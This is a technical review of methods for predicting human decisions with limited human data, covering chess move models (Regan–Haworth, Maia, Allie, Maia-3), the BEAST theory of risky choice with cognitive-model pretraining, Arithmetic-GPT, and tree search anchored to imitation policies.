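Matrix games have few actions and known payoffs. In chess, an engine has to estimate the values, which makes the game a closer match to the case of a strong strategist with a small amount of human data. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, fitted a two-parameter formula to the evaluations of Rybka 3, then a leading chess program. For each move they calculated δ, the amount by which it was worse than the engine's first choice, and a weight

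y = exp(−(δ/s)^c).

They then turned the weights into probabilities by setting each move's probability to p₀^(1/y), where p₀ is the probability of the best move, and requiring the probabilities to add up to 1. The sensitivity s reflects how well players notice small differences between moves, and the consistency c reflects how reliably they avoid moves they can see are inferior.

Suppose a position has three moves, and the second and third have a δ of 0.2 and 1 pawn. With parameter values fitted to players rated 1600, the formula predicts that they will choose the three moves 67%, 30% and 3% of the time. For players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, it predicts 75%, 25% and almost 0%.

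Regan and Haworth used tournament games between players with nearly equal international ratings, with one set of games for each 100-point step from 1600 to 2700. Each set had at least 5,000 moves, and the largest had about 25,000. Some results for games played from 2006 to 2009 are below.

| Rating | s | c | Engine's first choice played: predicted | Engine's first choice played: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
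| 2700 | 0.080 | 0.513 | 56.2% | 56.3% |
| 2400 | 0.100 | 0.492 | 52.3% | 51.8% |
| 2000 | 0.143 | 0.464 | 46.9% | 46.1% |
| 1600 | 0.168 | 0.436 | 44.0% | 42.9% |

The predicted rates are close to the actual ones, but the researchers fitted the formula to these same games. The formula does not raise move-matching accuracy, because it always gives the engine's first choice the highest probability. At 1600, its accuracy is 42.9%, the same as the engine's. Fitting improves only the probabilities, which would lower the log loss. A weak player's favourite move is often the engine's second or third choice, and no value of s or c can move it to first place.

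The fitting also provided some evidence that the formula is wrong in detail. The researchers first tried maximum likelihood, the standard method, which chooses the parameters that make the observed moves most probable. These parameters very poorly predicted how often players chose the first move and how large their average error was, which should not happen with a correctly specified model and thousands of observations. The researchers then switched to a method that matches the overall distribution of choices.

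### Human data already in the formulas

Regan and Haworth's model also uses human data beyond what went into fitting its two parameters. Before fitting them, Regan and Haworth noticed that players make larger errors when one side is far ahead, and they used more than 150,000 human games to rescale the engine's evaluations to correct for this. They also found that when the engine rated two moves as equal, people chose the first one on its list more often, and they adjusted for this too.

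Human data also shaped the formulas for matrix games. Camerer and colleagues chose the Poisson distribution partly because it fitted experimental data almost as well as a version with seven free parameters. Wright and Leyton-Brown selected their two-parameter model after comparing dozens of variations on the same 142 games. They later replaced the random level-0 player with richer descriptions of unstrategic behaviour, and *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016) reports that this improved every model of limited reasoning they considered. BEAST, a model of risky choice discussed in the next section, also has findings about people built into its equations.

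A human-blind system given one of these formulas would therefore receive human data in condensed form. Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend τ = 1.12 and λ = 0.20 (with payoffs in cents) as starting values. Anyone with the payoff table of a new game can use these values in the formula to predict how people will play. The two values summarise 13,863 choices, but they would count as zero in a human-data budget that included only newly recorded choices.

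## Pretraining on synthetic choices before using real ones

A theory of human choice can generate any number of artificial choices, and a neural network pretrained on them needs less real data. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, tested this on choices between gambles. With real data on about 100 gamble problems, their pretrained network predicted people's choices better than an identical network without pretraining did with data on about 400. Once both had data on 10,000 problems, they predicted almost equally well.

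### BEAST, the source of the artificial choices

The artificial choices came from BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), a psychological model of how one person chooses between two gambles, with no opponent involved. According to BEAST, the person chooses gamble A over gamble B if

(BEV_A − BEV_B) + (ST_A − ST_B) + e > 0.

BEV is the best estimate of a gamble's expected value and e is random noise. ST is an extra value that comes from mentally sampling the gamble's outcomes, and it reflects four tendencies:

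- expecting the worst outcome of each gamble
- treating all outcomes as equally likely
- caring whether an outcome is a gain or a loss more than how large it is
- preferring the gamble that is less likely to cause immediate regret

Suppose A pays 3 points for certain, and B pays 32 points with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. B has a slightly higher expected value, 3.2 points to A's 3. Treating the outcomes as equally likely strongly favours B, because B then looks worth 16 points. The other three tendencies favour A, which always pays something and turns out better 90% of the time. BEAST combines these influences to predict the share of people who will choose each gamble.

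The best-known alternative to BEAST is prospect theory, in which people accept the stated probabilities but give them distorted weights, and feel losses more strongly than gains. BEAST instead assumes that people doubt the description and choose what worked best in similar situations, as Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan (2026) explain in *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations*. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019) compared the two on 48 new problems. The mean squared error (the average squared difference between predicted and observed shares) was 0.0100 for BEAST and 0.0198 for the best version of prospect theory, or typical errors of 10 and 14 percentage points.

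BEAST's designers built it to reproduce 14 known oddities of human choice, and they fitted its parameters to experimental results.

### The training method

Bourgin and colleagues proceeded in four steps.

1. They sampled about 100,000 gamble problems from the range of problems that an earlier experiment had used.
2. They used BEAST to predict the share of people who would choose each gamble.
3. They trained a small neural network, with fewer than 10,000 parameters, to reproduce these predictions from the payoffs and probabilities.
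4. They fine-tuned the network on real choices, in steps small enough to preserve most of what it had learned from BEAST.

The result of the third step is called a cognitive model prior because it gives the network initial predictions about how people choose. Training on real choices can then correct those predictions where BEAST is wrong.

### How much real data the pretraining replaces

To measure the benefit, the team collected the choices13k dataset on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The dataset contains 242,879 judgments on 13,006 problems, averaging 16 people per problem. The team trained networks on different amounts of this data, up to 80% of the problems, and tested them on the remaining 20%. The table shows the mean squared errors, and its numbers of problems are approximate.

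| Share of training data | Problems | Pretrained | Not pretrained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.016 | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| 4% | 420 | 0.0138 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| 25% | 2,600 | – | – | 0.0009 |
| 50% | 5,200 | – | – | 0.0003 |
| 75% | 7,800 | – | – | 0.0002 |
| 100% | 10,400 | 0.00945 | 0.00947 | 0.00002 |

(The paper does not say outright that 0.020 is the error of the network without pretraining, but the rest of the curve leaves no other plausible reading.)

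With 1% of the training data, or about 1,900 judgments, pretraining reduces the typical error from 20 percentage points to 13. With 4%, the pretrained network does slightly better than the best of the other machine-learning methods, a random forest that had an error of 0.0141 after training on all the data. Pretraining therefore lowers the starting error, where it replaces more than 300 problems' worth of human data, but it replaces almost none at the end of the curve and does not lower the error floor.

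Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) retrained these networks for *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*. With all the data, the same network design had an error of 0.0100 with pretraining and 0.0130 without. A second design showed no benefit, with an error of 0.0134 with pretraining and 0.0133 without. So pretraining may still help some networks beyond 10,000 problems, depending on how researchers train them.

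### Results on the prediction competitions

Bourgin and colleagues also used data from two competitions, held in 2015 and 2018, in which researchers tried to predict choices in new gamble problems. The training data covered only 90 problems in the first competition and 210 in the second.

| Method | 2015 error | 2018 error |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network without theory | 0.0739 | – |
| Best method without theory | 0.0552 | – |
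| BEAST (updated for 2018) | 0.0099 | 0.0070 |
| Competition winner | 0.0088 | 0.0057 |
| Pretrained and fine-tuned network | 0.0053 | 0.0048 |

A network trained only on people's choices in 90 problems is too inaccurate to be useful. Its typical error is 27 percentage points, against 7 for a network first pretrained on synthetic choices. The 2018 result is a 31% improvement on BEAST. The paper gives this as 16%, which is actually the improvement on the winner.

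The designers of the pretrained network did not enter it in either competition, and they already had access to the test results. They also tried about 20,000 settings to find a good network design. Its scores are therefore less impressive than a competition winner's, and the test sets were small enough that luck could have affected them.

The official 2018 results are better evidence that theory can replace data. Plonsky and colleagues report that only one of the 20 entries used no psychological theory, and it came 16th. An entry based heavily on BEAST, with no machine learning, came second and was not significantly worse than the winner.

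They also expressed each model's accuracy as an amount of human data. They estimated how many people they would have to observe in a problem before the average of those people's choices predicted the next person's choice better than the model did. The estimate was about 24 people for the winner, 23 for the runner-up and 15 for the entry without theory.

### From laboratory participants to online participants

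Thomas and colleagues reproduced the network's error of 0.0053 on the 2015 competition, but found that it did badly at predicting the online participants in choices13k, with an error of 0.0277. BEAST had an error of 0.0253 on the same test, so fine-tuning on laboratory data had made the predictions for online participants slightly worse.

Transfer in the other direction was also poor. On the 2015 test problems, a network trained only on choices13k had an error of 0.0194, compared with 0.0138 for one that had first learned from BEAST and 0.0098 for BEAST alone. Nearly 200,000 online judgments were therefore less useful for predicting laboratory participants than a theory fitted to a small number of laboratory problems.

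The researchers suspected that online participants choose more randomly than laboratory participants. When one gamble was plainly better, usually 84% to 100% of laboratory participants chose it, compared with 62% to 97% online. So the researchers added two adjustments to the laboratory-trained network. The first treats 27.6% of online participants as guessing. The second multiplies the log odds of the remaining participants' choices by 0.62, which moves their probabilities towards 50%. If the original network predicts that 95% of people will choose a gamble, the adjusted one predicts 76%.

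This reduced the error on choices13k from 0.0277 to 0.0153, closing about 70% of the gap to a network trained on that dataset, which had an error of 0.0100. Estimating two numbers takes little data, as the previous section showed, so most of the adaptation to this new population probably needed very little. The remaining gap is harder to explain, and may partly reflect real differences in how the two groups weigh gambles.

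### Other ways to use the theory

Researchers can also combine BEAST with real choices without pretraining, and this may work better. The winner of the 2018 competition, now called BEAST-GB, takes as inputs BEAST's prediction for each problem and features based on the model's parts, then learns from human data how to correct that prediction. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) report in the journal version of *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* that BEAST-GB predicts better than neural networks trained on extensive data. They also found that it generalises well to new experimental settings, where the fine-tuned network failed.

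BEAST does not help in every setting. In *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, Marantz and Plonsky (2025) studied gambles described in words, without numbers. They fine-tuned OpenAI's large language model GPT-4o on 900 such problems, each with answers from about 31 people, and tested it on another 100.

| Training data for GPT-4o | Error |
|---|---|
| 900 problems in words | 0.0121 |
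| The same, plus 20,000 numerical problems labelled by BEAST | 0.0123 |
| The same, plus 935 numerical problems with real choices | 0.0110 |

The 935 real problems helped a little, and the 20,000 artificial ones did not help. Differences this small could be due to chance in a test of 100 problems, but the result fits the idea that BEAST mostly describes how people respond to numbers. GPT-4o had also already learned from a vast amount of human writing, so it had less to gain from a theory of human choice than an untrained network would. On numerical problems, BEAST-GB beat the fine-tuned GPT-4o, with an error of about 0.009 against 0.0104.

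Researchers have since applied the original method to other theories. In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake and colleagues (2026) first train a network to imitate a Bayesian model, which describes people as updating their beliefs by the rules of probability. They then fine-tune it on human behaviour until its predictions for held-out data stop improving.

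### A language model trained only on arithmetic

BEAST contains a lot of knowledge about people, so its success doesn't show what a system could do with general skill alone. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) came closer to testing this in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*. They trained a small language model, Arithmetic-GPT, on a million equations such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. Such calculations are needed to find the expected value of a gamble or the present value of a later payment. The training data included no human choices.

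Human data still entered the experiment in two places, one of which was the choice of numbers in the equations. The researchers drew probabilities from a distribution that matches the probability phrases in English, where values near 0 and 1 are common, and amounts from one that matches withdrawals from British bank accounts.

The final predictor also used human data. The researchers froze the trained model, gave it each pair of options as arithmetic, and recorded its internal representations of the first option's value, the second's, and the difference between them, each a list of 320 numbers. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the share of people who chose each option from these 960 numbers. The regression learned from real human choices, so Arithmetic-GPT's predictions of people relied on human data.

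The next table shows how much of the variation in people's choices each model explained on problems held out from the final fit. The risky choices are from choices13k, excluding trials that gave feedback. The intertemporal choices, between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later, are from the study's largest dataset of that kind.

| Model | Risky | Intertemporal |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic numbers | 57.7% | 83.7% |
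| Arithmetic-GPT, uniformly random numbers | 56.4% | 81.5% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, corrupted answers | 38.5% | 68.3% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, untrained | 33.1% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3, a large language model, given the options in words | 54.0% | 89.9% |
| Neural network trained directly on human choices | 62.3% | 84.9% |

Training on correct arithmetic made a large difference, while the realistic numbers added only one or two percentage points. Training on 10,000 equations worked as well as training on a million. Most of the system's information about people must therefore have come from the regression.

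The paper's main comparison with psychological theories is less strict. It reports 70.8% for Arithmetic-GPT and 51.5% for prospect theory on risky choices, but tests both on the data used to fit them, which favours a regression with 960 inputs over a theory with a few parameters. If prospect theory lost little on new problems, as seems likely, Arithmetic-GPT's advantage there would be closer to 6 points than 19. It might have no advantage on the smaller dataset from the 2018 competition. The comparison also leaves out BEAST, which predicts risky choices far better than prospect theory does. The result for intertemporal choices is much stronger, because the standard theory, in which value falls quickly at first and then more slowly with delay, explained only 36.1% even of the data used to fit it.

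### Knowledge of people and skill at computing value

A network pretrained on synthetic choices from BEAST can predict people before it is trained on any new choices, because the theory already includes the mistakes people make. Arithmetic-GPT can't do this on its own, because it can calculate which option is worth more but has no information about when people choose the other one. Applying the logit rule to the difference in expected value explains 31.6% of the variation in risky choices, and explaining the rest requires human data.

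The source of the choices also affected a language model's reasoning in a control experiment in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025). The researchers trained the model to predict the gamble choices of an artificial agent that maximises expected value, instead of human choices. Calculating expected value then became the main step in the model's written reasoning.

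General skill can still make human data more useful by giving a simple regression better inputs. But Zhu and colleagues varied the number of equations, not the number of human choices, so they did not measure how much this reduces the human data needed. As a rough estimate, the k/(2n) formula from the previous section implies that fitting 960 free weights to within 0.005 nats of their best log loss would take about 96,000 independent choices, while fitting three parameters would take 300. The researchers used a penalty that sets many weights to zero, so their regression probably needs fewer choices than that, but it could still need far more than a formula of imperfect choice does.

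## Chess models trained to imitate players of a given strength

Chess models can learn to imitate people without a theory of how people choose moves, but they have used millions of human games to do it. Each of the original Maia networks learned from 12 million games and matched 51 to 53% of the moves made by players at the level it was trained to imitate. The best later model matches 57%, and much of the improvement seems to come from better network designs. All these models had to learn chess itself from human games, so the number of games they used doesn't show how much human data a system that already played well would need.

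### How Maia works

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia using Leela's network design, which copies that of DeepMind's self-play program AlphaZero. They trained it to predict the move a person played, rather than the moves a search favoured, as in self-play. Maia receives the current position and the 12 half-moves before it, and gives every move a probability without searching ahead. Leaving out the earlier moves reduced accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and adding a small search reduced it by 5 to 10.

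Each of the nine rating bands has its own network, trained on about 410 million positions sampled from that band's games, at 34 per game. By comparison, 12 million games of self-play are enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman strength.

| Band used for training | Band predicted best | Accuracy in that band |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
| 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
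| 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
| 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

Each network's accuracy peaks at or slightly above the rating band it was trained on and falls on either side. The 1900 network matched only 46% of moves by 1100-rated players, no better than the best self-play engine did on any band. Tang and colleagues later found a larger loss when a network trained on weaker players predicted stronger ones. The 1100 network matched 45.9% of moves by players rated 2000 or more, while the 1900 network matched 53.2%.

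McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained a network to predict whether a player's next move would be a blunder, meaning one that lowers the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. They trained it on 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves. On a test with equal numbers of each, it was right 67.7% of the time when given only the position, and 71.7% when also given information such as the players' ratings and remaining time. It did far better than Maia at this task, so a model that predicts moves well is not necessarily the best at predicting blunders.

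### Maia-2: one model for every level

Separate networks for each rating level can make inconsistent predictions. Maia's 1100 network might predict the correct move in a position where its 1700 network predicts a mistake, although real players rarely get worse as their ratings rise. Tang and colleagues found that the predicted probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in about 1% of positions for Maia and 27% for Maia-2.

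Maia-2 is a single network with a skill embedding, a learned list of numbers, for each of 11 rating ranges. One part of the network extracts features from the position, and a second part weights those features using both players' embeddings. The network can therefore learn chess once and adjust its predictions for different players. Changing the player's own rating changes the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating does so in at most 6%.

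The Maia-2 dataset contains 169 million games selected from 5.14 billion on Lichess. It includes only rapid games, in which each player has roughly 8 to 15 minutes, because Lichess ratings at different speeds are not comparable. It also has a limit on the number of games for each combination of the two players' rating ranges, so that games between average players do not dominate. Unlike Maia, Maia-2 receives the current position without any earlier moves.

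### Allie, Maia-3 and ChessMimic

*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduces Allie, a model that predicts the next move from all the moves so far, as a language model predicts the next word. Allie's training started from the weights of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Allie represents a player's rating as a mixture of two learned vectors, one for a rating of 500 and one for 3000. A rating of 1500 is 60% the weak vector and 40% the strong one, so games at every level help to train both.

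Allie was trained on 91 million blitz (fast chess) games and correctly predicted 55.7% of human moves in a new test set. The Maia network closest to each game's rating predicted 51.6%. That comparison may be unfair to Maia, because Zhang and colleagues, who developed Allie, describe Maia as using only the current position, while the original Maia paper says it also uses earlier moves. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 predicted 53.7%, although the researchers knew of no specific chess training. Its general training text may have included many human games.

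Allie also predicts when a person will resign and how long they will think, with a correlation of 0.70 between predicted and actual thinking times. A version that searches longer in positions where people would think longer raised move-matching accuracy only to 55.9%.

Maia-3, by Monroe and colleagues, represents the board as 64 separate squares. An added component learns how the squares relate in each position, so two distant corners can be closely connected if a bishop can travel between them. The largest version, with 79 million parameters, reached 57.1% accuracy on Allie's test set. A version with 5 million parameters, about one seventieth as many as Allie, reached 55.4%, close to Allie's result. *Matilda* (2026), which uses Maia-3 to model human play in a chess system, describes it as the most accurate human move predictor.

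Johnson (2026), in *ChessMimic*, returned to training a separate network for each 100-point rating band. The networks use recent moves and the time left on the clock as well as the position. On a month of blitz games, ChessMimic predicted moves more accurately than Maia-2 in every band, and its accuracy fell between that of the 5-million and 23-million-parameter versions of Maia-3. High accuracy therefore does not require a single model for all levels. But Maia-2 has no access to earlier moves or the clock and learned from slower games, so the result does not show that separate networks are better.

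### Which results can be compared

The table groups results by test set. All three Lichess test sets exclude early and hurried moves, as in the original Maia study. The last row is Ailed, a small chess model whose accuracy was measured on its own validation data.

| Model | Human games used for training | Test set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, five networks | 12 million each, no bullet | Maia: December 2019, no bullet, equal ratings | 50.8–52.9% (best band) |
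| Maia, 1500 network | 12 million, no bullet | Maia-2: December 2019, rapid ratings | 51.4% |
| Maia-2, smaller dataset | 21.3 million rapid | Maia-2 | 52.7% |
| Maia-2 | 169 million rapid | Maia-2 | 53.3% |
| Maia, closest network | 12 million each, no bullet | Allie: 2022, blitz | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 169 million rapid | Allie | 52.0% |
| Allie, half the data | about 45 million blitz | Allie | about 54.7% |
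| Allie | 91 million blitz | Allie | 55.7% |
| Maia-3, 5M parameters | blitz, 2023 to July 2025; number not given | Allie | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, 79M parameters | same | Allie | 57.1% |
| Ailed | about 48,000 | own validation data | 40.7% |

(Bullet is the fastest form of chess, with a minute or less per player.)

Even among rows with the same test set, most differ in several ways. Only two pairs differ in the amount of data alone: the two versions of Maia-2 and the two versions of Allie. Maia-3 can't provide a point on the learning curve because Monroe and colleagues do not report the number of training games and did not test smaller datasets.

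### Gains from data and gains from design

Tang and colleagues trained the smaller version of Maia-2 on games from the same source as Maia's. Using about eight times as many games raised its accuracy by 0.5 points, or less than 0.2 points per doubling. The gain was 0.2 points for players rated below 1600 and 0.7 for those rated 2000 or more. This fits Monroe and colleagues' finding that predictions of strong players have more room to improve, although the strongest group had only 8,181 test positions.

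The researchers attribute 73% of Maia-2's improvement over Maia to its design and 27% to the extra data. That calculation compares Maia-2 with the 1500 network at every level, which disadvantages Maia with weak and strong players. If we use the best of the three Maia networks they tested for each group, Maia averages 52.4% accuracy. Maia-2's improvement is then only 0.8 percentage points, and the extra data accounts for about 62% of it. This split may still undervalue the design, which also made up for Maia-2 not seeing the earlier moves that Maia uses.

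Allie benefited more from data than Maia-2 did. Halving its dataset lowered accuracy by 1 percentage point, while halving the training time made little difference. Allie has 15 times as many parameters as Maia-2, and larger networks usually need more data. It also went through its dataset about 40 times, so the version with half the data was trained on each game about 80 times. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the amount of human data was the main limit on their model.

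The next table compares the effects of data with those of other changes.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Maia-2: 21.3 million to 169 million games | 0.5 |
| Allie: about 45 million to 91 million games | 1.0 |
| Allie: 124 million to 355 million parameters | 1.2 |
| Allie: 355 million to 774 million parameters | 0.3 |
| Maia-3: 5 million to 79 million parameters | 1.7 |
| Maia-3: better representation of how squares relate | 0.7–0.8 |
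| Maia-3: adding the seven previous positions | 1.4 |
| Maia: 1100 network instead of 1900, players below 1600 | 3.0 |
| Maia: 1900 network instead of 1100, players at 2000 or more | 7.4 |

At these dataset sizes, having games by the right players matters much more than having more games. A limit based only on the number of games would not account for this difference. Information about the person's recent moves also improved prediction more than doubling the dataset did in either experiment.

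These figures may understate the value of data, because they measure only how often the model's first choice is right. Tang and colleagues report a perplexity of 4.07 for the full Maia-2, against 4.67 for the best Maia network, but give no perplexity for the version trained on less data. The extra games could have improved the probabilities the model gives to less likely moves without changing many of its first choices.

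### Below a million games

A useful human-data budget would probably have to be far below 21 million games, where the error curve is almost unknown. Fitting the earlier formula, error(n) = floor + a · n^(−b), to the two Maia-2 results shows how uncertain the curve is. Two points can't determine three unknowns, so the table assumes two plausible values of b.

| Human games | Accuracy if b = 0.5 | Accuracy if b = 0.25 |
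|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17% | 45% |
| 100,000 | 42% | 49% |
| 1 million | 50% | 51% |
| 21.3 million (measured) | 52.7% | 52.7% |
| 169 million (measured) | 53.3% | 53.3% |

Both curves pass through the measured results and nearly agree at a million games, but they differ by 28 points at 10,000. Ailed's 40.7% falls between the curves' predictions of 37% and 48% for 48,000 games. Its design and test data are different, so this result doesn't show which curve is closer. The true curve may also have a different shape from both when data is this scarce.

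Even a well-measured curve of accuracy against data for these models would not show how much human data a strong strategist needs to predict people, because these models use human games to learn both how chess works and how people play it. Allie learned the rules this way. Its first choice was legal in virtually every position from human games and in 96.6% of random positions with the king in check. A self-play engine already plays by the rules and is far better at tactics than most of the players it would have to predict.

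On Tang and colleagues' test set, the best version of Leela matched 44.5% of human moves without training on any human games. According to the two curves above, a network learning from scratch would need between 7,000 and 160,000 human games to reach that accuracy. Fine-tuning Leela would start at 44.5%, so it might need fewer games to reach 50%.

The most direct chess test would be to fine-tune a self-play engine on increasing numbers of human games and plot how accurately it predicts human moves. The papers on Maia, Maia-2, Allie and Maia-3 report no such experiment. Monroe and colleagues came close to the necessary setup by using the same basic design for Maia-3 and for a version of Leela trained on self-play games, but they trained the two separately and did not report fine-tuning the Leela network on human games.

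*Well-Calibrated Result Probabilities and Human Move Prediction for Elite Classical Chess* (2026) describes another model, which combines Stockfish's evaluations with about 266,000 games between players rated at least 2400. The model also uses the output of an existing network that imitates people, so its predictions rely on more human data than this modest set of games.

A proper test could use two networks with the same architecture, one already trained by self-play and one with random weights. Researchers would train both on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million human games, then measure log loss and accuracy on the same held-out positions. The difference in how many games they need to reach the same log loss would show how many human games self-play can replace.

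## Search held close to an imitation of human play

Jacob and colleagues added search to networks that imitate people, and kept the search close to the imitation. In chess and Go, this predicted people slightly better than imitation alone and played far better. In Diplomacy, it predicted people equally well and played better. The networks had already learned from tens of thousands to millions of human games, so the results show what search adds when human data is plentiful, but not how little human data would be enough.

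### The anchored-choice formula

Suppose a player wants good results but also wants to stay close to an anchor policy τ. If Q(a) is the estimated value of action a, we can express the trade-off by choosing the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · D(π ‖ τ).

As before, λ sets the strength of the pull towards the anchor. The best policy, π*, is

π*(a) = τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

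To check this, we can rearrange the formula to get Q(a) = λ · ln[π*(a)/τ(a)] + λ · ln Z. Substituting this into the objective gives, for any policy π,

λ · ln Z − λ · D(π ‖ π*).

Only the second part depends on π. It is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so no other policy does as well.

The table applies the formula to a position with three moves.

| | Move A | Move B | Move C |
|---|---|---|---|
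| Anchor τ | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Value Q | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Policy with λ = 1 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Policy with λ = 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.59 |

With λ = 1, the three anchor probabilities are multiplied by 1, 1.11 and 1.35 before rescaling, so the policy hardly changes. With λ = 0.1, the multipliers are 1, 2.7 and 20, and the best move becomes the most likely one. Move C overtakes move A when λ drops below about 0.17. Lowering λ to that point would change log loss but not move-matching accuracy.

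The logit rule from the section on imperfect choice is a special case of anchored choice, in which the anchor is uniform and so contains no human data. τ(a) is then the same for every action and cancels out, leaving the logit rule with a precision of 1/λ. That section used λ for the precision itself, so a high λ meant accurate play there, but here it means a strong pull towards the anchor.

### When search should improve prediction

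The formula also shows when a little search will help. Suppose we start from the anchor alone and raise 1/λ slightly above zero. The log loss on human moves then falls at a rate equal to

(average value of the moves people play) − (average value of moves drawn from the anchor).

A small amount of search improves the predictions if people's moves are better on average than the imitation's, as judged by the search's values. If the imitation already predicted people perfectly, the two averages would be equal and any search would make the predictions worse. The log loss is lowest at the λ where the model's moves are, on average, exactly as good as people's.

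In the example, suppose people choose the three moves 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Their moves are worth 0.09 on average, and the anchor's are worth 0.06. A λ of about 0.35 closes this gap and gives probabilities of 48%, 32% and 19%. Adjusting this one number reduces the excess log loss from 0.047 nats to 0.001. A few hundred human choices are enough to fit it, so nearly all the human data in such a system goes into the anchor.

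### Tree search with a human prior

Strong chess and Go programs often use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a new position. A network estimates the value of that position, and the search updates the average value of every move along the path. At each step it follows the move with the highest

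Q(a) + c · τ(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Here n(a) is the number of times the search has tried move a, N is the total for all moves in that position, and τ(a) is the probability that a policy network gives move a. The constant c controls how much weight τ(a) gets. After the last simulation, the program's policy gives each move a probability equal to its share of the visits.

Grill, Altché and colleagues explain in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) why this procedure resembles anchored choice. Let A be the number of legal moves, and let v(a) = (1 + n(a)) / (A + N) be a move's share of the visits, counting one extra visit for each move. The rule then becomes: follow the move with the highest

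Q(a) + λ · τ(a) / v(a), where λ = c · √N / (A + N).

This expression is the rate at which Σ v(a) · Q(a) − λ · D(τ ‖ v) rises as v(a) increases. Each simulation therefore visits the move that most improves the trade-off between value and closeness to τ. In an ordinary program, τ comes from self-play. If τ instead comes from a network that imitates people, the closeness term pulls the search towards human play.

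Here the anchor comes first in the KL divergence, which changes the exact solution to λ · τ(a) / (α − Q(a)), with α chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-move example with λ = 0.1, this gives 0.19, 0.14 and 0.67. The two solutions differ much more when the pull towards the anchor is weak. With λ = 0.01, this solution still gives move A, the human favourite, a probability of 2%, while the exponential formula gives it less than one in a trillion. If a person then played move A, the exponential formula would have a much larger log loss.

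Grill and colleagues also prove that if the target policy stayed fixed, no move's share of the visits would differ from the probability that policy gives it by more than (A − 1)/(A + N), where A is the number of legal moves and N is the number of simulations. This limit is small for long searches, but with 30 legal moves and 50 simulations it is 36 percentage points.

In their preprint, Jacob and colleagues write this objective with a plus sign before λ and say that λ grows with √N. Both appear to be misprints. With a plus sign, the objective would reward a policy without limit for moving away from the anchor. Grill and colleagues have a minus sign, and their λ shrinks roughly as c/√N once N is much larger than A. Zhang and colleagues, who used the same kind of search in Allie, give the same sign and scaling. With this scaling, quadrupling the number of simulations halves the pull towards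 human play unless c is doubled.

### Chess and Go results

Jacob and colleagues added a search of 50 simulations to three of the original Maia networks and to their own Go network, which imitates professionals. The same networks supplied the value estimates, which they had learned from human games. The searches used nothing from self-play, so lookahead was the only addition.

The next table shows move-matching accuracy in percent, with standard errors of about 0.1 or less.

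| Network and players predicted | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100, rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Maia 1500, rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Maia 1900, rated 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go network, professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

The best setting raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for players rated 1900, but by only 0.2 for players rated 1100. On the Go data, the best previous result was 57.7%, so most of the improvement over older models came from search. The gain for Maia 1900 is about as large as Allie's gain from doubling its dataset, though the models and test sets differ.

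For example, c = 2 makes λ about 0.29, where values in chess run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. If people choose one of two moves twice as often as the other, the search will prefer the less popular move when it raises the expected score by about 10 percentage points. If they choose one nine times as often, the difference has to be about 23 points.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that a small search made Maia's predictions considerably worse. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the earlier study's use of a standard engine's parameters. Their own results fit that explanation, since accuracy falls below the plain network's in every row once c reaches 0.5.

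They also measured log loss and, at each setting, played 1,000 games between the network with search and the same network without it. Both sides sampled their moves from their policies, and a draw counted as half a win.

| c | Maia 1900: log loss | Maia 1900: score | Go: log loss | Go: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1.440 | – | 1.388 | – |
| 10 | 1.429 | 72.2% | 1.362 | 73.2% |
| 5 | 1.422 | 79.5% | 1.359 | 80.5% |
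| 2 | 1.418 | 88.0% | 1.362 | 87.6% |
| 1 | 1.443 | 92.2% | 1.391 | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.529 | 94.4% | 1.478 | 96.4% |

Visit counts can't be used to calculate log loss, because a human move that the search never tried would have zero probability and therefore infinite loss. The researchers instead calculated the smooth policy that the visit counts approximate. The improvement in log loss is real but small, equivalent to reducing Maia 1900's perplexity from 4.22 to 4.13.

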